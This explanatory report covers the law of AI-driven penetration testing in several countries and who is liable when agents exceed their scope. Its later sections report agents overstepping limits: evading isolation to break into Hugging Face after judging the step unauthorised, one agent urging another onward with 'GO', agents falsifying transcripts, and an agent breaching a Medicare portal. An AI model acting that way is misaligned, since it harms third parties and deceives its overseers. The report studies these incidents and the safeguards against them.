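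Permission counts only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its courthouses as well as its networks. Deputies arrested two Coalfire testers inside a county courthouse at night. The testers were carrying a letter of authorisation, but the sheriff thought the state couldn't permit a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors charged the men with burglary and possession of burglary tools, then dropped the case a few months later. In January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000. The same dispute can arise on a network, for example when a client authorises a test of servers it rents from another company.

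### United States

The main US federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Other provisions punish damage. The Act applies to practically any computer connected to the internet and has no exception for research. It doesn't define "authorization", so courts disagreed for years about whether the Act covered people who had a login but broke the rules on using it.

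The Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. By six votes to three, the Court held that he hadn't broken the CFAA. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as a folder he has no right to open, but not by opening a permitted file for a bad reason.

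The Court left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorised, or whether written rules can too. Suppose a guest of the hotel chain changes the booking number in a web address and sees a stranger's reservation. The site's terms forbid this, but the software doesn't prevent it. The guest probably hasn't committed this crime if only technical barriers count, but he may have if written rules also count. Testers often look for this kind of flaw, where a necessary barrier is missing.

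In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must also try to avoid harm, and must use the findings mainly to make that kind of product, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify. According to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, the department had long taken this position informally.

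The policy instructs federal prosecutors but gives researchers no right that a court would enforce. State and foreign prosecutors can still use their own hacking laws. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy has no effect on civil claims either. Under the CFAA, a company can usually sue if an intrusion costs it at least $5,000 in a year, and investigating one can easily cost that much. The Justice Department could also withdraw the policy. Because it generally has five years to bring charges, a later administration could in principle prosecute research done while the policy was in force.

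An operator who used an agent for unrequested research would have to meet the same conditions. Whether the operator had tried to avoid harm would depend partly on how they had set up the agent, for instance on whether the scaffold stopped it after it opened one customer's record or let it read 50,000.

The United States has no general offence of supplying hacking tools, but federal law punishes people who sell devices designed mainly for secretly intercepting communications and people who traffic in passwords with intent to defraud. Someone who supplies another kind of tool can be guilty of helping with a customer's crime, but only if prosecutors prove that the supplier meant to help.

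### United Kingdom

Britain's main hacking law is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Under section 1, it is an offence to make a computer do anything in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, get past any protection or cause damage. The maximum sentence is two years.

Good intentions are no defence. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated to a tsunami appeal through a website, then worried that the site was fraudulent and typed in a web address that tested it for a common flaw. A London court convicted him in 2005. The judge accepted that he meant no harm and expressed regret at convicting him, but fined him £400.

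Section 3A makes it an offence to make or supply an "article", which includes a program, intending that somebody will use it to commit a hacking offence, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" that way. Obtaining a tool is a crime only if the person means to use it to commit such an offence or to pass it on for that purpose. A tester who downloads Metasploit for an authorised job is therefore safe, but its publisher is at greater risk, because it can be convicted for supplying the tool while believing that others are likely to misuse it. Rapid7 (2021), which owns Metasploit, listed the Act's restrictions on testing tools among its concerns when the government asked for views on the law.

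Ministers now accept that section 1 needs changing. In March 2026 the government minister Lord Katz told the House of Lords that the Home Office was preparing a "limited defence" for trusted researchers who spot and report flaws (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). He was answering an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, who wanted Parliament to act at once. Lord Fuller objected that even a limited defence risked creating a hacker's charter. In May the government announced in the King's Speech that it would reform the Act as part of a National Security Bill. It expected to introduce the bill that year, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*. By late November the expected date had slipped to 2027 (Martin, 2026, *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*).

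The planned defence may turn out to be very narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which relies on unnamed people whom officials had briefed, reports these conditions:

- The defence would cover only scanning of systems that face the internet.
- The researcher would have to stop on identifying a flaw, without confirming that it was real or checking how serious it was.
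- Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people hold that accreditation, or roughly 0.4% of the country's cybersecurity workforce.
- Researchers would have to carry out the tests personally.

The proposals didn't address whether a test by an AI agent would count as personal. Even if such a test did count, an ordinary agent would break the condition about stopping. In the hotel example, the model repeated its step from a fresh session to rule out a fluke, which took it past the point where a researcher would have to stop. System owners usually want that confirmation before they act, and maintainers already complain about unconfirmed reports. The government's caution is understandable, since an intruder caught early could claim to be a researcher, and accreditation lets police check that easily. But most people who find flaws in their spare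 time would get nothing from the reform.

The bill would also create Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let the authorities restrict a suspected hacker's activities before there is enough evidence to prosecute. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, reports that officials expect to introduce these orders in late 2027 or early 2028. The minister did not describe the researchers' defence as covering section 3A, so a tool's publisher would be no safer than before.

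### Germany

Section 202a of the German criminal code punishes people who get past a computer's protection and access data not meant for them. Section 202c, added in 2007, sets a prison term of up to two years for preparing that crime by making, obtaining, selling or distributing passwords or "computer programs whose purpose is" to commit it. The same rule applies to preparing to delete or alter somebody's data, as KriPoZ's *Anlage 2 Synopse* (2024) shows.

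German testers feared that section 202c had made their tools illegal, and a manager at a security company, a university lecturer and a Linux user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the court declined to hear the complaints, because it thought the section didn't threaten what the three were doing. It reasoned that the section covers a program only if somebody developed or modified it intending it to be used for these crimes, not if it is merely suitable for them. That intention must show outwardly, for example in the program's design or in how its maker advertises it. Dual-use tools therefore fall outside the section. A tester can even obtain real malware for an authorised test, because the tester isn't preparing a crime.

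The decision did not help researchers who test without permission, because section 202a still covers them. In 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 in such a case. A customer had hired him to find the cause of a software problem. He found a password stored in readable form in a program made by Modern Solution, used it to open the company's database, and saw that the data of many other businesses' customers was exposed. A higher court upheld the conviction, even though the flaw was real. Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), Germany's society for computer science, complains that the law takes no account of why somebody looked for a flaw, although the EU now requires manufacturers to report some flaws.

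Germany's federal justice ministry published a draft reform in November 2024 (BMJ, 2024). Under the draft, access would not count as unauthorised if a researcher intended to find a flaw and report it to somebody responsible, and the access was necessary to find it. The draft would also have raised the penalties for serious attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and parliament never passed the draft.

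The next coalition promised legal certainty for researchers. The ministry told heise online (*Hacker Paragraph*) that it was examining how to provide this and would consider the comments on the old draft, but it gave no timetable. The law was still unchanged in August 2026. Kipker points out in *The new cybercriminal law* that the draft left section 202c alone, so reviving it wouldn't settle the argument about tools. The computer science society says in its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register, *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2026), that researchers still have to prove their work is legitimate under section 202c. The court's 2009 reading ought to protect most of them in the end, but it doesn't stop a prosecutor from opening an investigation and seizing their computers first.

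### Belgium and Portugal

Belgium has protected researchers by statute since February 2023, and the rules now form part of its 2024 cybersecurity law. A person can lawfully look for flaws in a Belgian organisation's systems without asking first if they meet several conditions. The researcher must not intend fraud or harm, and must do no more than is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw. A short report must reach the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of the discovery, and a full one within 72 hours. The researcher can't publish the flaw without the centre's agreement. Some bodies, such as the intelligence services, have to agree in writing before anyone tests them.

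These deadlines assume that a person notices the flaw when the test finds it. An agent left running unattended might find a flaw on Friday evening that its operator doesn't read about until Monday. If the 24 hours start when the agent finds the flaw, the operator has lost the protection by then. Starting them when a human reads the log would give operators a reason to put off reading it. A sensible precaution is for the scaffold to alert somebody at once.

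Portugal added a similar protection to its cybercrime law in a December 2025 decree that took effect in April 2026. Researchers must aim only to find flaws they didn't create and to improve security by reporting them. They can't seek profit beyond their normal pay. They must report at once to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, keep the data confidential, and delete it within ten days of the fix.

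The Portuguese law also bans particular techniques, including phishing, stealing passwords, installing malware and overloading a system until it fails. These bans are clearer than a general duty to be proportionate, and a programmer can build most of them into an agent's scaffold, but they also rule out much of a full penetration test. An operator could lose the law's protection if its agent even once used a stored password it had found to reach the next machine, as agents do on practice networks.

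Both countries protect people who find and report flaws. Neither law was written for somebody who publishes a tool and finds nothing.

### The treaties behind the national laws

National laws are similar partly because about 80 countries, including all five discussed here, are parties to the Budapest Convention of 2001, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty. Article 6 requires them to punish anyone who, "without right", makes, sells or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences, intending that somebody use it for such an offence. Its second paragraph excludes liability where the purpose isn't criminal, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

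The drafters' official commentary explains that the word "primarily" was a compromise. An offence limited to programs made exclusively for crime would have been almost impossible to prove, while one covering every program that can serve a crime would have included ordinary software. The drafters expected their wording to exclude most dual-use tools. Countries can opt out of most of the article, and the United States did so for tools meant to damage data or disrupt systems.

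EU Directive 2013/40 sets similar minimum rules for member states, except Denmark. Its preamble says that people who produce tools for legitimate purposes, such as testing a system's security, should be liable only if they directly intend a criminal use. It also says that a person commits no crime by testing a company's defences at the company's request. The directive doesn't require countries to protect researchers who have no permission, though they can, as Belgium and Portugal have.

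The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, repeats most of this. Article 11 covers tools and has the same exclusion for authorised testing. Article 53 is weaker on research without permission, since it only encourages states to recognise the contribution of legitimate security researchers, to the extent that national law permits their work. More than 60 states signed the convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and at the start of 2026 it had far fewer than forty.

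British law is stricter than these treaties require. The treaties require countries to criminalise supplying a program only if it was designed mainly for crime and the supplier intended a criminal use. Section 3A applies to any program, and the supplier need only believe that it is likely to be used in a crime.

| Country | Access without permission | Supplying a hacking tool | Good-faith research without permission |
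|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Crime under the CFAA; unclear whether written rules alone can close off access | No general offence; liability for intentionally helping a crime | Federal charging policy only |
| United Kingdom | Crime under section 1, even if the attempt fails | Crime if the supplier intends criminal use or believes it likely | No defence; a limited one expected in a 2027 bill |
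| Germany | Crime under section 202a if the person gets past a protection | Crime if the program's purpose is criminal | No defence; 2024 draft lapsed |
| Belgium | Crime | Crime if the tool is mainly designed or adapted for hacking | Statutory protection, with 24-hour and 72-hour reports |
| Portugal | Crime | Crime if the program is intended for unauthorised access | Statutory protection, with a list of banned techniques |

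Several of these laws often apply to a single test. If an operator in Leeds directs an agent at a Portuguese hotel's server in Frankfurt, meeting Portugal's conditions won't necessarily satisfy a British or German prosecutor. The hotel's written permission is more useful because it authorises the access in all three countries.

### Publishing an agent for strangers

No court or prosecutor appears to have decided how a tool-supply offence applies to someone who publishes an AI testing agent for anyone to use. The closest cases concern people who sold ordinary hacking tools. Taylor Huddleston, an American programmer, sold NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely. He at first described it as a product for honest administrators, but he had advertised it on a forum for hackers. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to helping with computer intrusions and admitted that he had intended customers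 to misuse the program. The court sentenced him to 33 months in prison, but because of his plea it never had to decide how much a seller must know about his customers.

If the company behind Ferret published the tool's code for everyone and advertised it to penetration testers, US prosecutors would struggle to show that the company intended to help with any particular break-in. The company might be sure that some criminals would download Ferret, but that general knowledge is very different from wanting one of them to succeed.

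German law would also probably favour the company, since Ferret's purpose is authorised testing and section 202c excludes dual-use tools. The outcome could change if Ferret included a function for writing ransom notes, which no ordinary test needs. The purpose of a bare scaffold is harder to establish, because the only evidence may be a page of instructions. If somebody else rewrote that page for criminals and published the result online, the new version might fall under section 202c even though the original did not.

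The company would face the most legal risk in Britain, because of the word "likely" in section 3A. Suppose 10,000 strangers download Ferret and one in 1,000 is a criminal who will use it. The chance that any given copy goes to a criminal is 0.1%, which nobody would call likely, but the chance that at least one copy does is over 99.99%. The Act leaves unclear which figure matters. Judging each copy separately seems better, because otherwise it would be a crime to publish almost any popular security tool, which Parliament can hardly have intended. But a publisher could then supply hundreds of criminals without meeting the test for "likely", as long as careful users far outnumbered them.

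Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutors' cases in England and Wales, helps a little. Prosecutors should consider what the tool can do, whether people widely use it for legitimate purposes, and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. For example, they can consider whether the supplier sent the tool to a closed and vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. If Ferret's publisher posts the code openly, American export rules won't cover it, but a British prosecutor could treat the open posting as evidence against the company.

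Japan's Supreme Court has considered a very similar problem in copyright law. Isamu Kaneko wrote Winny, a free file-sharing program that many people used to copy films and music illegally, and prosecutors charged him with helping them. In 2011 the court upheld his acquittal. It held that the publisher of a program with lawful uses is guilty only if he knows of a specific offence about to happen, or if he knows and accepts that more than an exceptional few of the users will probably break the law. The second condition depends on the share of users who are likely to offend, so expecting a few offenders isn't enough. The ruling isn't binding outside Japan, and a court might be stricter about a tool that can shut down a hospital than about one that copies films. But the test would fit the wording of section 3A quite well.

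A publisher's beliefs about misuse can also change after release. In November 2026 the NCSC warned that attackers were using red-teaming agents, Artex above all, which makes it harder for maintainers of such software to say they never expected misuse. The warning didn't measure what share of users were criminals, so it doesn't prove that misuse of a given copy is likely. But each new version is a new act of supply, and a maintainer who kept adding features after learning that most downloads came from criminals would be in a much worse legal position than at first release.

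If the company hosts Ferret instead, customers never receive the program, and it isn't clear that selling access counts as supplying an "article" under British law. Ferret's answers might count, since an "article" can be data and the company sends customers the exploits Ferret writes. The German offence covers hosting more clearly, because it includes making a program accessible in some other way. A host also learns more about its customers than a publisher does. If it sees in its logs that somebody is attacking a series of unrelated companies and keeps the account open, it can no longer say that it knew nothing about that operator.

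## Who is responsible when an agent goes beyond its permission?

An agent can also attack an organisation that neither its host nor its operator meant it to target. In 2026 agents did this to the AI platform Hugging Face, an Australian government agency and several other organisations. No court appears to have convicted anyone or awarded damages over these attacks so far. Criminal law suits such cases poorly because it mostly depends on what a person intended. Negligence and contract law suit them better, and will usually put most of the responsibility on whoever ran the agent.

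### What a tester's permission contains

Testers call the written terms of a test the rules of engagement. NIST's 2008 testing guide includes a template. Besides the permitted systems, dates and methods, most versions cover:

- nearby systems that are off limits
- whether testers may try passwords they find
- people to call on each side, including somebody who answers at night
- events that stop the test, such as traces of a real intruder

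A client may not be able to authorise every test on a system that someone else hosts. Large cloud companies generally publish standing rules that let customers test the software they run on rented machines, but not the shared equipment underneath. If a supplier runs the whole of a payroll website, the client may be able to authorise little more than attempts to break into its own account, so the tester also needs the supplier's agreement.

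Human testers use common sense when the agreement authorising a test doesn't cover a situation. If they reach a page with an unfamiliar company's logo, they stop and phone someone. Strobes' *Best Practices for AI Penetration Testing*, a vendor's guide, says that an agreement covering human testers doesn't automatically let an agent do whatever it considers relevant. That may overstate the law, since permission to test usually leaves the choice of tools to the tester. But a client who agreed to testing by one careful person may not have expected a program to work through the night. XBOW's *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing*, also from a vendor, recommends adding a list of prohibited actions and the points at which a human must approve the next step.

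### One test, three ways out of scope

Suppose the hotel chain now wants its live network tested. It hires a testing firm, which runs a free, published scaffold on its own computers and connects it to a model that an AI company hosts. The firm is the operator and the hotel chain is the client. Three things go wrong in one week.

The agent finds a login on a hotel server it is allowed to test. The rules let it try logins only on listed systems, but it uses this one on a partner airline's loyalty scheme, which is not listed, and reads some members' records.

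On Wednesday the agent attacks the server that takes restaurant bookings. The hotel had listed every address under its own web domain, but the booking address leads to a supplier's machine. The supplier's service goes down for the evening.

The rules also forbid touching the live reservation system "during business hours". A human tester would probably ask what that means for a hotel. The agent interprets this as nine to five, starts testing the system at 8 p.m. on Friday and slows check-in for two hours.

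The firm started the agent, so it bears some responsibility in each case. It is most clearly at fault over the airline, because it had the target list and could have blocked every other address. The hotel shares the blame for the restaurant server because it offered a machine it didn't own, although a careful tester checks who owns an address before attacking it. The hotel was the victim of the slow check-in, but it also wrote the vague sentence. The scaffold's developers and the model company are responsible mainly if their product failed to do something they had promised, such as enforce a target list.

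### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI restarted an internal evaluation using ExploitGym, a set of exploit-writing exercises. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work without internet access and in isolation from each other, but they got around both restrictions. By 11 July they were breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

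Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored more than to steal the answers, and the attack didn't improve their scores. Many had exercises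 that were impossible to solve. OpenAI says its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed.

The most important finding about responsibility is that agents joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal. METR's account is good evidence for this because its investigators read the agents' reasoning. However, they relied heavily on AI systems to sort the transcripts, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR didn't check OpenAI's separate account of events.

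Other developers then looked for similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Claude models had reached it in six of those runs and entered the systems of three organisations, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. That is about one run in 23,500, so a developer that launches tens of thousands of agents at a time should expect an occasional failure. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. Meta blamed a setup error by Irregular, which was evaluating the model for it, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

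### The Medicare portal

An agent broke into an Australian government website after someone at OpenAI asked it to research medical spending, not to test security. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and texts that the government gave to parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

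OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review, but didn't tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff didn't open the message until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the message arrived. The email described a "security vulnerability", much as an outside researcher would. Coordinated disclosure fits this case poorly because the agency needed to know about a break-in as well as a flaw, and the sender's own agent had carried out the break-in.

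Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences" and assigned a taskforce to consider them. His deputy called the incident relatively minor. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, which may require companies to report such break-ins.

### How an evaluation differs from a customer's test

In an evaluation like OpenAI's, the target is a practice system, so no outside owner sets the scope or is available to answer questions. The developer deliberately lowers the safeguards, and the agents work towards a score. OpenAI found that they rarely gave up, even when an exercise looked impossible. In a customer's test, the provider's safeguards normally stay on, and finding nothing serious is a good result.

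These differences suggest that an agent is less likely to exceed its permission in a customer's test. But a customer's network has real connections to suppliers and partners, which a practice network should not have, so an agent that does exceed its permission can more easily reach another organisation's systems.

Blame is also simpler to assign after an internal evaluation than after the hotel's test, where four parties can blame each other. OpenAI built the model, set the task and ran the agents, so it has nobody else obvious to blame.

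### Intent and knowledge in criminal law

Nobody at the testing firm meant the agent to enter the airline's system, and in most countries that is a strong defence to a hacking charge. The American offences generally require intentional access. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), suggests that a company might still be liable under a provision that punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission and "recklessly causes damage". It argues that a company could be reckless if it turned off a hacking model's safeguards and left the model some connection to the outside.

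However, recklessness in this provision concerns only the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the access. Cohen and colleagues cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers and disrupted them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 although he hadn't wanted to cause damage. But Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to confine its agents.

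If the firm's staff later see that the agent is inside the airline's system and leave it running, the access starts to look intentional. An operator who deliberately aims an agent at a stranger is in the same position as someone who uses any other hacking tool.

Executive Order 14409 directs the US attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This may lead to more cases, but an executive order can't change what prosecutors have to prove. In August 2026, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a hacking claim against Perplexity, whose agents had covertly entered Amazon customers' accounts. Those agents were acting on behalf of human users, so the ruling doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent goes beyond its permission.

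British and Australian law have much the same gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic British offence requires an intention to get unauthorised access. The law firm asks whether it should also be a crime to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh calls for a prosecution, but the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that one would be very difficult because an agent can't legally have intent. Prosecutors would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the person or company that deployed it.

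Some scholars want liability that does not depend on intent. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should hold AI programs to objective standards of conduct and make the people and companies behind them responsible for breaches. Gabriel Weil proposed treating the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that a developer would pay for some harms even if it had been careful. Courts have not adopted either proposal for AI agents.

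### Negligence and California's suit

A victim can sue for negligence without proving intent, but has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm and that this failure caused the loss. Even then, courts in many places are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties are strangers. The supplier whose restaurant bookings failed for an evening might therefore struggle to recover its lost income.

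Much of the argument over Hugging Face would be about what OpenAI could have foreseen. The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, notes that the ExploitGym paper, which had co-authors from OpenAI, had already described agents looking beyond their assigned flaw. In its tests GPT-5.5 completed 210 exercises, but 90 of them didn't count because the model had used a different flaw. This is only modest evidence, since finding another way into a practice machine is much less serious than attacking a real company. OpenAI's own records are more damaging. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was.

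The next company will find it harder to say it couldn't have known. A new California law, Assembly Bill 316, also stops defendants who developed or used an AI system from blaming the system. They can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the harm, or that others share responsibility.

Hugging Face's chief executive has said he doesn't plan to sue OpenAI, but California sued the company on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of being a public nuisance. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

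According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Those figures would support the deception claim if a court accepts them. The nuisance claim looks harder to prove, because it requires interference with rights that the public shares, and the agents broke into one company's systems, so Bonta will presumably rely on the risk of more serious harm.

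California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any related profits. But for a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

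### Contracts and insurance

Contracts help decide who pays, at least among the parties that signed them. The client in a testing contract typically promises that it has the right to authorise testing of every listed target, and agrees to cover claims if it doesn't. The tester accepts responsibility for going outside the agreed scope, often up to a fixed limit. Free scaffolds usually come with a licence that disclaims all liability, and model companies' terms generally make customers responsible for using the product lawfully.

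The airline did not sign the contract, so it can sue the firm for more than the contract's liability limit. It could also sue several parties at once and leave them to claim against each other. The table applies these general principles to the hotel's test, though no court has decided a case quite like it.

| What happened | Who probably answers to the victim | Who probably bears the cost | What could change this |
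|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used a login on the airline's system | Testing firm | Testing firm | A scaffold or model seller had promised to block unlisted targets |
| Agent took down the supplier's server | Testing firm and hotel | Hotel, if it promised that it could authorise the target | The firm should have noticed who owned the server |
| Agent slowed the hotel's check-in | Testing firm | Firm and hotel share it | The contract defines business hours elsewhere |

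Testing firms usually carry professional liability insurance, which covers careless mistakes but not deliberate crimes. Whether it covers an agent's unplanned attack depends on the wording of the policy. General business liability cover may also exclude generative AI, since Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for it in January 2026. A firm that relies on agents should therefore ask its insurer what is covered before the test.

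### Which professional habits carry over

Written scope carries over to agents most easily. Some scaffolds already check each target against a file of permitted addresses, and a programmer can add dates and methods to that file. *APTS*, a draft standard for automated testing platforms from the security non-profit OWASP, has 173 requirements, 26 of them on enforcing scope. Astra Security's *OWASP APTS* explains that a platform has to enforce the limits both during setup and while the agent is running.

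The standard dates only from April 2026, and nobody appears to have measured whether platforms that follow it go out of scope less often. In the hotel's test, such a file would have kept the agent out of the airline's system and required someone to enter actual hours for the reservation system. It wouldn't have protected the restaurant supplier, whose server was on the list.

The evidence for enforcing limits outside the model comes mostly from failures. OpenAI's agents continued after identifying their actions as out of scope. Anthropic's models were wrongly told that they had no internet access, which gave them reason to treat real companies as practice targets. Blocking that access would have prevented those break-ins however the models classified their targets. But OpenAI's agents got around the technical limits placed on them, so an operator needs more than one barrier and someone watching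 for breaches.

Activity logs have proved useful for finding out what happened. Anthropic used them to find two victims that hadn't noticed anything, and OpenAI used them to discover the Medicare break-in, about eight weeks late. To stop an attack, a person or program has to read the log while the agent is running, and the agent must not be able to edit it. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

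Cohen and colleagues advise companies to also keep a record of who decided to reduce a safeguard, what risks they considered and how they planned to contain them. A careful record can help a company defend itself against a charge of recklessness, though a careless one may prove that the company knew about the danger and went ahead.

Human approval is the hardest practice to maintain at an agent's speed. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, an average of at least one every ten seconds, which is too fast for anyone to review each one properly. It is more realistic to require approval only before the agent exploits a flaw or uses a login somewhere new. A person who saw the airline's name in such a request would probably have refused it. There seem to be no published trials of how often reviewers catch a bad request, and people who approve dozens of harmless ones may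 well stop reading them.

The scaffold also has to verify that the approval comes from an authorised person. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent paused because it recognised that its next step would be unauthorised. Another agent then wrote "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline.

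## Who should be allowed to use the strongest agents, and can users be vetted?

A clear scope and a careful log don't stop a criminal operator from misusing an agent, so Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their strongest hacking help for users they have vetted. The companies can establish fairly well who an applicant is, but not whether the owner of a particular system has agreed to have it attacked. Vetting also has no effect on people who run open-weight models.

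### The access programmes

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations it had chosen access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and on 2 June it announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries. It looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to decide whom to protect first, but it leaves out most penetration testers and nearly every small company.

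Other security workers can apply to a broader scheme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Since October 2026 the scheme has had three tiers, all of which include the company's strongest models. The tier determines which safeguards Anthropic relaxes. Glasswing members are moving into the highest tier.

OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced them in August, days after delaying its Astra model for reaching critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

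| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Identity or business check; multi-factor login |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration tests, exploit development | Evidence of real testing work; background checks; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Tests of systems such as power grids | Review together with the US government; up to 25 users |
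| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Identity check; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration tests, exploit development | Separate approval and stronger verification |

The step from Blue to Red access matters most for someone running an AI testing agent. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models respond to advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

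Anthropic bans users in every tier from extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that overload a service, even if the system's owner has agreed.

### What applicants have to show

A testing firm that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access needs one strong piece of evidence in its own name, which can be a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises testing services and employs two certified testers. It must also supply a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months.

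These requirements would stop somebody who had just registered a fake company, but a patient attacker might still meet some of them. A CVE credit was good evidence of an honest career when finding a flaw took years of training, but OpenAI's agents have found flaws in the Linux kernel for about $1,270 each. A criminal could use such an agent to find one flaw, report it and get the credit. Anthropic says that meeting its requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers can look further.

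Both companies also try to prevent the theft of approved accounts. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins, devices controlled by the organisation and limits on outgoing network connections. OpenAI accepts requests to its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, only from approved internet addresses. An attacker may find it easier to take over a real tester's account than to pose convincingly as a tester. Someone took a similar approach when they used a hacked police printer to request Cobalt Strike.

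Approved users give up some privacy in return. Anthropic requires them to let it keep records of their use to check for misuse, and by default people review what its automated monitors flag. The default retention period for the newest model in the programme is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Organisations that already have an exemption can keep it. OpenAI decides separately whether a Daybreak user can have its data deleted immediately.

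The records help catch attackers, but they may contain details of unfixed flaws in clients' systems, which makes them worth stealing. Anthropic is preparing to let customers keep the records on infrastructure they control, while its automated monitoring still runs on them.

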